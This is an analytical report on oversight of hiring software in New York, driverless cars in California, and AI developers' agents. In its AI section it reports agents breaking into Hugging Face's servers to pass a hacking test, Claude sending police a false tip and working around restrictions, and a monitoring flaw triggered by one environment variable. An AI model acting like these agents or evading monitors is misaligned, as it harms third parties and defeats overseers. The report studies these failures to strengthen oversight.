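DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP committed to clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking of complaints, regular use of the technology office, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. Investigators would also interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law, which gains business if enforcement tightens.

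DCWP resisted the recommendations that would have reduced its dependence on complaints. It did not agree to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The agency has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner in January 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he dealt with discrimination by AI. A city council member says in *Mamdani's Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (Documented, 2026) that the new budget would let the agency add more than 70 staff in a year. The law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect tougher and more sophisticated enforcement in its November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

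It is less clear whether hiring software is a priority. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes campaigns against hidden fees, subscription traps and underpayment of delivery workers, but doesn't list enforcement of Local Law 144 among them. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still described the Comptroller's recommendations as something the agency might carry out. The city has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees under *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

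### What the law achieved anyway

The law created a market for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms, and their database of audit results gives researchers figures on commercial hiring tools that vendors had seldom made public. Employers also had to find out what their software does. One told Wright and colleagues that it has stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still uses them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think this internal rethinking is the most likely way for the law to change the industry.

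It is unclear whether applicants benefit. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias, but no law requires an employer that switches off its software to do the same with the people who then select candidates. A job seeker who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 can't know whether a human recruiter would treat them better or worse.

The law has had mixed success as a model for other places. Cunningham and Witt trace Connecticut's new AI law, whose rules on hiring tools start in October 2027, partly to New York's. Connecticut kept the notices but left out the compulsory audit, although courts there may consider an employer's own bias tests as evidence in discrimination cases. Illinois did almost the reverse of New York. Since January 2026, it has banned employers from using AI in ways that have discriminatory effects, but it doesn't require the audits that could reveal such effects.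 New York's audits would be more useful alongside a ban like that, because a bad result would then have a direct legal consequence.

### Who could have found the missing audits

Employers know whether they use a covered tool, and the law makes only them responsible for the audit. Vendors know which employers use their software, but the law gives them no duties, and a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. Auditors know which clients paid for an audit and then kept it private, but the law doesn't require them to tell anyone. The complaint system depends on applicants, who know the least. Someone who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them, and even trained students struggled to find the documents.

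That left DCWP, which Wright and colleagues believed had no power under the law to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did. Its staff could at least have read employers' websites or written to companies named in federal discrimination cases. The Comptroller's team looked for leads in those cases and in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

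Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. A public register would end the need to search for audits, but an employer that considers itself exempt would not register. Wright and colleagues would therefore change the definition first, so that the law covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. An investigator could then determine whether the law applies by examining the software, without reconstructing how a hiring manager used it.

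## California's permits and suspensions for driverless cars

Each company that runs cars without drivers in California needs a state permit, which the state can restrict or withdraw. California therefore knows which companies run these cars, whereas New York City doesn't know which employers use hiring software. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways, two days after three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure without hitting anyone.

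The DMV was slower in October 2023, when it took 22 days to suspend Cruise, a rival company whose car had dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. This was partly because the DMV did not at first know about the dragging.

### Who watches a driverless taxi

| Overseer | What it sees | How soon | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's remote staff | Camera views and data from a car that needs help | Within seconds or minutes | Advise the car or tell it to stop |
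| Police and emergency services | The car's behaviour on the road | Immediately | Stop the car, issue a notice of a violation, order the fleet out of an emergency area |
| DMV | Permit applications, crash reports, police notices, mileage | From a day to three months | Refuse, restrict, suspend or revoke a permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Data on passenger trips | Mostly every quarter | Refuse or suspend permission to carry passengers |
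| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Crash reports and reports of defects | Within five days for the worst crashes | Investigate, demand information, order a recall |

Before a company can apply to open its service to the public, it must test its cars for at least 50,000 miles with a driver in the seat and then at least 50,000 miles without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The application must include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk.

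The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to sign its documents under penalty of perjury. To add a new type of road, such as freeways, the company must apply again and test for another 25,000 miles. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV has substantial discretion because it decides how much testing is enough.

Companies need separate approval from the utilities commission to carry passengers. When the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, Waymo still needed the commission's approval to start in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

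NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, does not approve cars before sale the way the FDA approves many medical devices. It learns of problems afterwards, mostly from the companies. A company that decides its software has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and send California's DMV a copy on the day it files.

### Remote staff

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer and brake a car from another location, and remote assistants, who help while the software continues to drive. An assistant can give the car information or a new goal, such as a way around an obstacle, or tell it to come to a safe stop. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants. The safety case must explain what triggers a request for help, what the assistant can see, how long the signal takes on average and at worst, and how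 the company trains its staff.

This arrangement suits a car that has stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed. It is much weaker when the software misses a problem, because an undetected lane closure won't trigger a request for help.

How quickly remote staff respond also matters. Since July 2026, they have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That is fast enough to move a car out of a fire engine's way, but a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers more than half a mile in that time.

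### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise staff did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

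Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later concluded that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. But Cruise's staff had known about the dragging before the meetings and had chosen to play the video without mentioning it. The DMV left its meeting unaware of the dragging, the most important fact about the crash.

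Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA. It paid penalties of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the utilities commission. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were small for a General Motors subsidiary that had received billions from its parent. Losing the permits did more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

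The authorities held the company responsible here, which does not always happen. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber.

### What California has changed since

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The rules let it impose partial restrictions, such as limits on the number of cars or on the areas, types of road and weather in which they may drive. If the DMV suspects an imminent hazard, it can also demand details of an incident at short notice and suspend a company that doesn't answer.

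The rules also give police a way to act on traffic violations by driverless cars, which they previously could not cite. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they let it go because their citation forms had no box for a driverless car. Since 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself.

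In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers or hands it to a company representative. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The rules attach no fine to the notice, but after receiving it the DMV can demand video and sensor data, and can restrict the permit if it finds a pattern.

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This power covers sudden emergencies, so it doesn't obviously help with roadworks that a highway agency has planned for weeks.

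Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This minimum still wouldn't cover the dragging in the Cruise case, which happened after the collision, though the DMV can ask for later footage.

### From Phoenix to the freeway ban

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began in Phoenix, Arizona, where its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the incidents on 20 April.

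The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven driverless cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. SFist (2026) published a passenger's account of a car speeding past construction trucks with police in pursuit. He wrote that he "felt utterly helpless". Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month. It told Quartz (2026) that the decision was voluntary and that it had notified state and federal regulators.

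On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall its software. It told NHTSA that the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June.

The cars later returned to the freeways, and between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. Waymo issued another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how, three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones on Route 101 near Burlingame. This incident led to the ban.

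The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A motorist's video of it spread on social media.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November. It applies to Waymo's public service and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A spokesperson told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrections made after the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

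The DMV did not announce the order until 17 November. That day, Waymo said it had paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order covers only California. The pause also affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo told Paoletto (2026) that it wanted to evaluate its performance.

### Recalls and fixes that did not hold

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. Waymo runs the fleet itself and updates the software remotely, so no car had to go to a garage. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

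One recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix, so it is keeping its cars off freeways for now. It had handled an earlier recall over flooded roads similarly, by restricting where the cars could drive in bad weather. NHTSA (2026) accepted that restriction as an interim measure but required Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

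Waymo can install an ordinary software update without approval from the DMV or NHTSA, and some updates have not worked. Cars entered closed lanes after both the June and the November updates, though the June update may not have covered the situations the cars met in the autumn.

Waymo's school bus recall followed a similar pattern. The company issued it in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, since most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. The freeway ban is stricter because Waymo must convince the DMV that its next fix works before its cars can return to freeways.

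### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In September 2026 it reported 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

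Waymo's researchers described how they estimate the crash rate for human drivers in a 2025 paper on 56.7 million driverless miles. They divide the crashes police recorded in the counties where Waymo operates by the miles people drove there, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

They also raise the human rate, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. That is reasonable, since Waymo must report its own crashes whether or not anyone calls the police. If the September figures use the same correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without it.

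The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

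The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is strong, but it has little bearing on the freeway ban. The comparison counts crashes, and the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused none. The 2025 paper also left out freeways. Even 271 million miles is too few for a firm comparison of deaths, because human drivers at the national average rate would have had only about three fatal crashes in that distance. A car could drive past road workers at speed many times before it killed one, so a regulator that waited for the crash statistics to change would act too late.

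### Why the DMV could act in two days

The DMV's rules define an imminent hazard as a condition likely to cause severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The DMV therefore didn't have to find the cause of the incidents or wait for someone to get hurt. Waymo could ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV would have to hold it within 21 days of the request. The ban would stay in force in the meantime.

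Giving one agency this much power carries a risk, because a company's first appeal goes to the agency that made the decision. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, runs the hearing. Partial restrictions reduce the harm from a mistaken order. After the ban, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

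The DMV also had an easier job than most of the regulators in the earlier cases. Waymo controls all its cars and can keep the whole fleet off freeways by changing its software. The cars make their mistakes in public, where police, road crews and other drivers can film them, whereas a tumour that software missed may stay hidden for years.

The response looks slower when measured from the start of the problem. The autumn incidents began in October, weeks before the ban.

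### Where the regulators depend on the company

Part of the delay may come from gaps in what companies must report. The DMV's rules require reports on crashes, immobilised cars, system failures and mileage. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything or breaking down may not appear in any of these reports. The DMV can ask only about incidents it knows of, including those it finds on social media.

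Even the new police notices can reach the DMV through the company. After a traffic stop, the rules require the company, but not the officer, to forward the notice to the DMV. If an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, the officer must send copies to both the DMV and the company.

Companies also usually decide whether their software has a defect, and California's rules give them a reason to delay declaring one. The DMV may immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving software. The November recall covered Waymo's whole fleet, so the DMV could have taken all of the company's California cars off the road. The DMV restricted only freeway driving, a proportionate response to a freeway problem. But another company might put off declaring a defect it can't yet fix, even though federal law penalises late reports.

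California could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to report every entry into a closed road within days, as they already do for serious crashes. It could also have police send every notice directly to the DMV. These changes would help the DMV learn of an incident before the company decides how to describe it, though they would not have given the DMV the missing part of Cruise's video.

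## AI developers' oversight of their own agents in 2026

When an AI company tests an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, nobody outside the company can see what it does unless it reaches someone else's computers. By contrast, police and road crews can see a Waymo driverless car enter a closed lane. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took actions on other organisations' systems that neither company had intended.

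OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what went wrong in testing and in the company's own work. The developer is the first overseer in these settings because it holds the records of what the agents did and controls the computers they run on. Only the developer can watch an agent at work and switch it off, though a victim can block an intruder and a regulator can ask for records later.

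Agents are also less restrained during testing. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and testers often turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

### From a log entry to a halt

To oversee an agent, developers first log its commands, the results and usually its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Other AI models screen these logs. At OpenAI, these models pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the safety, security and research teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

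A monitor can examine each of an agent's actions separately or the session as a whole. OpenAI built a whole-session monitor for long-running agents, because steps that look harmless individually may together break a rule. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user whether to continue.

Developers screen agent sessions in several stages because a single monitor can raise too many false alarms for staff to investigate. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If an automated investigator then dismisses 99% of the false alerts and one of the correct ones, staff receive about 18 alerts, 8 of them correct. Staff can investigate that many properly, but two of the ten dangerous sessions never reach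 them, and they don't know those sessions exist.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That is a strong incentive to leave some work unmonitored, and OpenAI did so until the summer of 2026.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Some of the agents began leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw examples of both in late May. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was.

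On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

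Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. They ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents refused to take part. Others recognised the problem but carried on, including one that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning.

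Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its network, and on 20 July it connected this activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It informed the public on 21 July (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

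Stopping the agents took even longer. OpenAI began ending the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert, but it did not stop all training and use of the main research model until 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### Why the alerts did not stop the agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed early warnings. OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would detect something new.

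An earlier alert might not have been enough, since on 27 June the staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it, and let the test continue. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Presumably the people on call in June lacked such rules.

The decision to test without the usual safeguards also mattered. In a later experiment, OpenAI's models were less likely to attack outside systems, in some cases at least 100 times less likely, when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Testers have good reason to remove safeguards, because leaving them in place would underestimate what a model can do. But the test environment then needs closer monitoring than the product, and OpenAI had monitored it less closely.

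### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's case involved a much smaller action and a much longer delay. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, saying it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

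*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its AI had sent the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published its report two days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, searched their records and found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. It did little harm for that reason, not because of Anthropic's oversight.

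| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | 11–13 July | 18 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| When the developer noticed | 19 July, after warnings since late May | More than two months later |
| When the developer told the organisation affected | 20 July | 7 October |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July | 9 October |

Anthropic's report also covers cases in which Claude ran commands on a server or reached data that should have required permission or payment. Anthropic believes most of these cases came from persistence, with Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

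Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be "minimal". Outsiders can check this in the Philadelphia case, because the police confirmed what happened to the tip. They can't check most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three on 30 July. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

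Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three cybersecurity incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also showed internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

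The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Reviewing those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 85 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI. But the first search failed because nobody had given the agent all the right transcripts or noticed that some were missing. The mistake was discovered because the company had to prepare its records for someone else.

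Anthropic published these results on 9 September, more than seven weeks after the Philadelphia tip. The tip is consistent with them, since a false tip is less serious than a break-in. But a search for break-ins can easily miss an agent that uses an ordinary web form in the normal way. To catch the problem, a monitor has to recognise that the form goes to homicide detectives and that the information is invented.

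### Who was answerable

OpenAI accepted responsibility, writing that the incident "should never have occurred". Two internal bodies have reviewed its response: the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own safety leaders that makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety and security. Anthropic answered to the police and the affected agencies mainly by telling them what had happened. It also said it was changing Claude's training.

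Afterwards, OpenAI gave two outside research groups access to investigate the agents' behaviour, and the European Commission asked questions about incidents.

Legal responsibility is harder to assign. US law on computer break-ins mainly concerns people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and no person at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's system. Hugging Face could instead argue that OpenAI was negligent, and the warnings in May and June would help its case. Blaming the on-call staff would be unfair if, as seems likely, OpenAI had never told them to stop a test for this kind of behaviour.

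### OpenAI's two pauses

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

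Like Waymo's repeated software updates, these measures addressed one failure but did not prevent the next. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI then rebuilt its training environments to work without a live internet connection and had its strongest models attack them. The models still found weaknesses, including new routes to the internet, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. Its monitors now automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

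### A halt within 35 seconds

In July, OpenAI had no single place from which to stop every copy of a model, but it announced one in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Olivier (2026) writes in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that one reason for the change was an alert that had not led to the expected stop.

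Each time a job needs more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitor or a member of staff has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that a stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent can't keep itself running by disabling it.

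The 35-second halt begins only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, and they then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The whole sequence could therefore take just over an hour, and the halt is about 1% of that. OpenAI is trying to make the halt instantaneous, but faster decisions would save far more time. It is also working on a way to end a test if staff don't answer the page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

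That would mean a false alarm could interrupt a costly training run. For a severe alert, the risk is probably worth taking, because OpenAI can restart a job it stopped by mistake but can't undo a break-in.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI also wants to settle more questions before a run begins. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument California requires for driverless cars.

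In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that the agents can't reach the internet. The evidence could be the results of attempts to break out, the share of sessions monitored, and a record of how quickly staff stopped the job in a drill. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations, and the investigation of earlier cases where models did something unintended.

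OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Engineers have long experience with aircraft and nuclear reactors, but each more capable AI model may behave in ways that no earlier one did. A claim that agents can't reach the internet would have looked reasonable to many people at OpenAI in the spring of 2026.

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review fills a gap, because a review just before release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which was never meant for release. But OpenAI both writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, whereas a robotaxi company has to convince the California DMV, which can refuse a permit.

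### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had a real-time monitor for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than paging someone and waiting for an answer.

It would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, though, because that assignment involved visiting real web pages. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the risk without relying on a monitor to judge each form and website, but the company learns less about how Claude behaves on the real internet, where its customers use it. If Anthropic restores access, it will need a way to tell a harmless form from a sensitive one.

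### AI models as monitors

Both companies now depend on AI to monitor their agents, a method with weaknesses that more computing power won't remove. A monitor built by the same company may share the blind spots of the model it monitors. Monitors that read chains of thought also need models to keep writing down what they are doing. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, the model may learn to leave out that reasoning without behaving any better.

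Monitors might also accept a poor justification for an unauthorised action. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after another agent posted a message telling it to proceed. A monitor that reads the same messages could make the same mistake unless its developer has tested it on such cases.

These are reasons to check monitors independently, and outside testers did find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Monitoring is still worth doing, because the July agents left plain evidence in their reasoning and no person was reading it.

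### Overseers with something to lose

Stopping its own agents is expensive for a developer. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays" from its response. It also argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). There is no evidence that money influenced the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. But the company that judges whether continuing is safe also gains from continuing, which is a poor arrangement when the evidence is unclear.

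Developers also write the standards they apply to themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had rewritten two of the risk thresholds in its safety policy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but outsiders will find those reasons easier to believe if someone independent has reviewed the evidence.

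OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for disclosure, because they published most of the known embarrassing facts about these incidents, including the missed warnings in May and June. But the public can't know what they left out, and OpenAI made its first announcement only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

The main argument for leaving oversight to developers is speed. OpenAI wants safeguards that work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and no regulator could read a million sessions a day or stop a job in 35 seconds. The argument is convincing for monitoring and halting agents. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and had already replaced some of the stolen credentials when OpenAI called.

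The need for speed is a much weaker reason to leave every other decision to the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common standards and stronger public institutions that can test models and support independent assessments. OpenAI did not have to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after it found the agents inside its systems. It could have waited while someone with no stake in the results investigated what the agents had been doing there since May.

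## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Before that summer's incidents, hardly anyone outside the two companies had examined the systems they used to contain and monitor their agents.

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's AI systems and publish what they find, but they can't order the company to fix anything, and the company can ask them to leave.

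### Testing from outside and working inside

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets them send tasks to a model and receive its answers. This works well for measuring what a model can do, such as how long a programming task it can complete. It doesn't show which agents a company monitors internally, what those agents have permission to do, or who reads the alerts.

In March 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit, tried working inside Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the company's system for monitoring its agents. The employee found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to examine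 it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning the model through an API would not have exposed the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

Evaluators on site can also interview the staff who run a safety system and compare their answers with the records. Even preparing for an evaluator can reveal problems. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access while gathering transcripts for METR.

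Security is another reason to work on site. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and attackers can steal those. METR (2026) reported two near-misses of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Company laptops and offices reduce this risk, but evaluators in the building may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate workspaces, logs of what evaluators open, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor.

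### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, list seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before the work starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, the model's own behaviour | All three, at a minimum |
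| How do they gather information? | Access to systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
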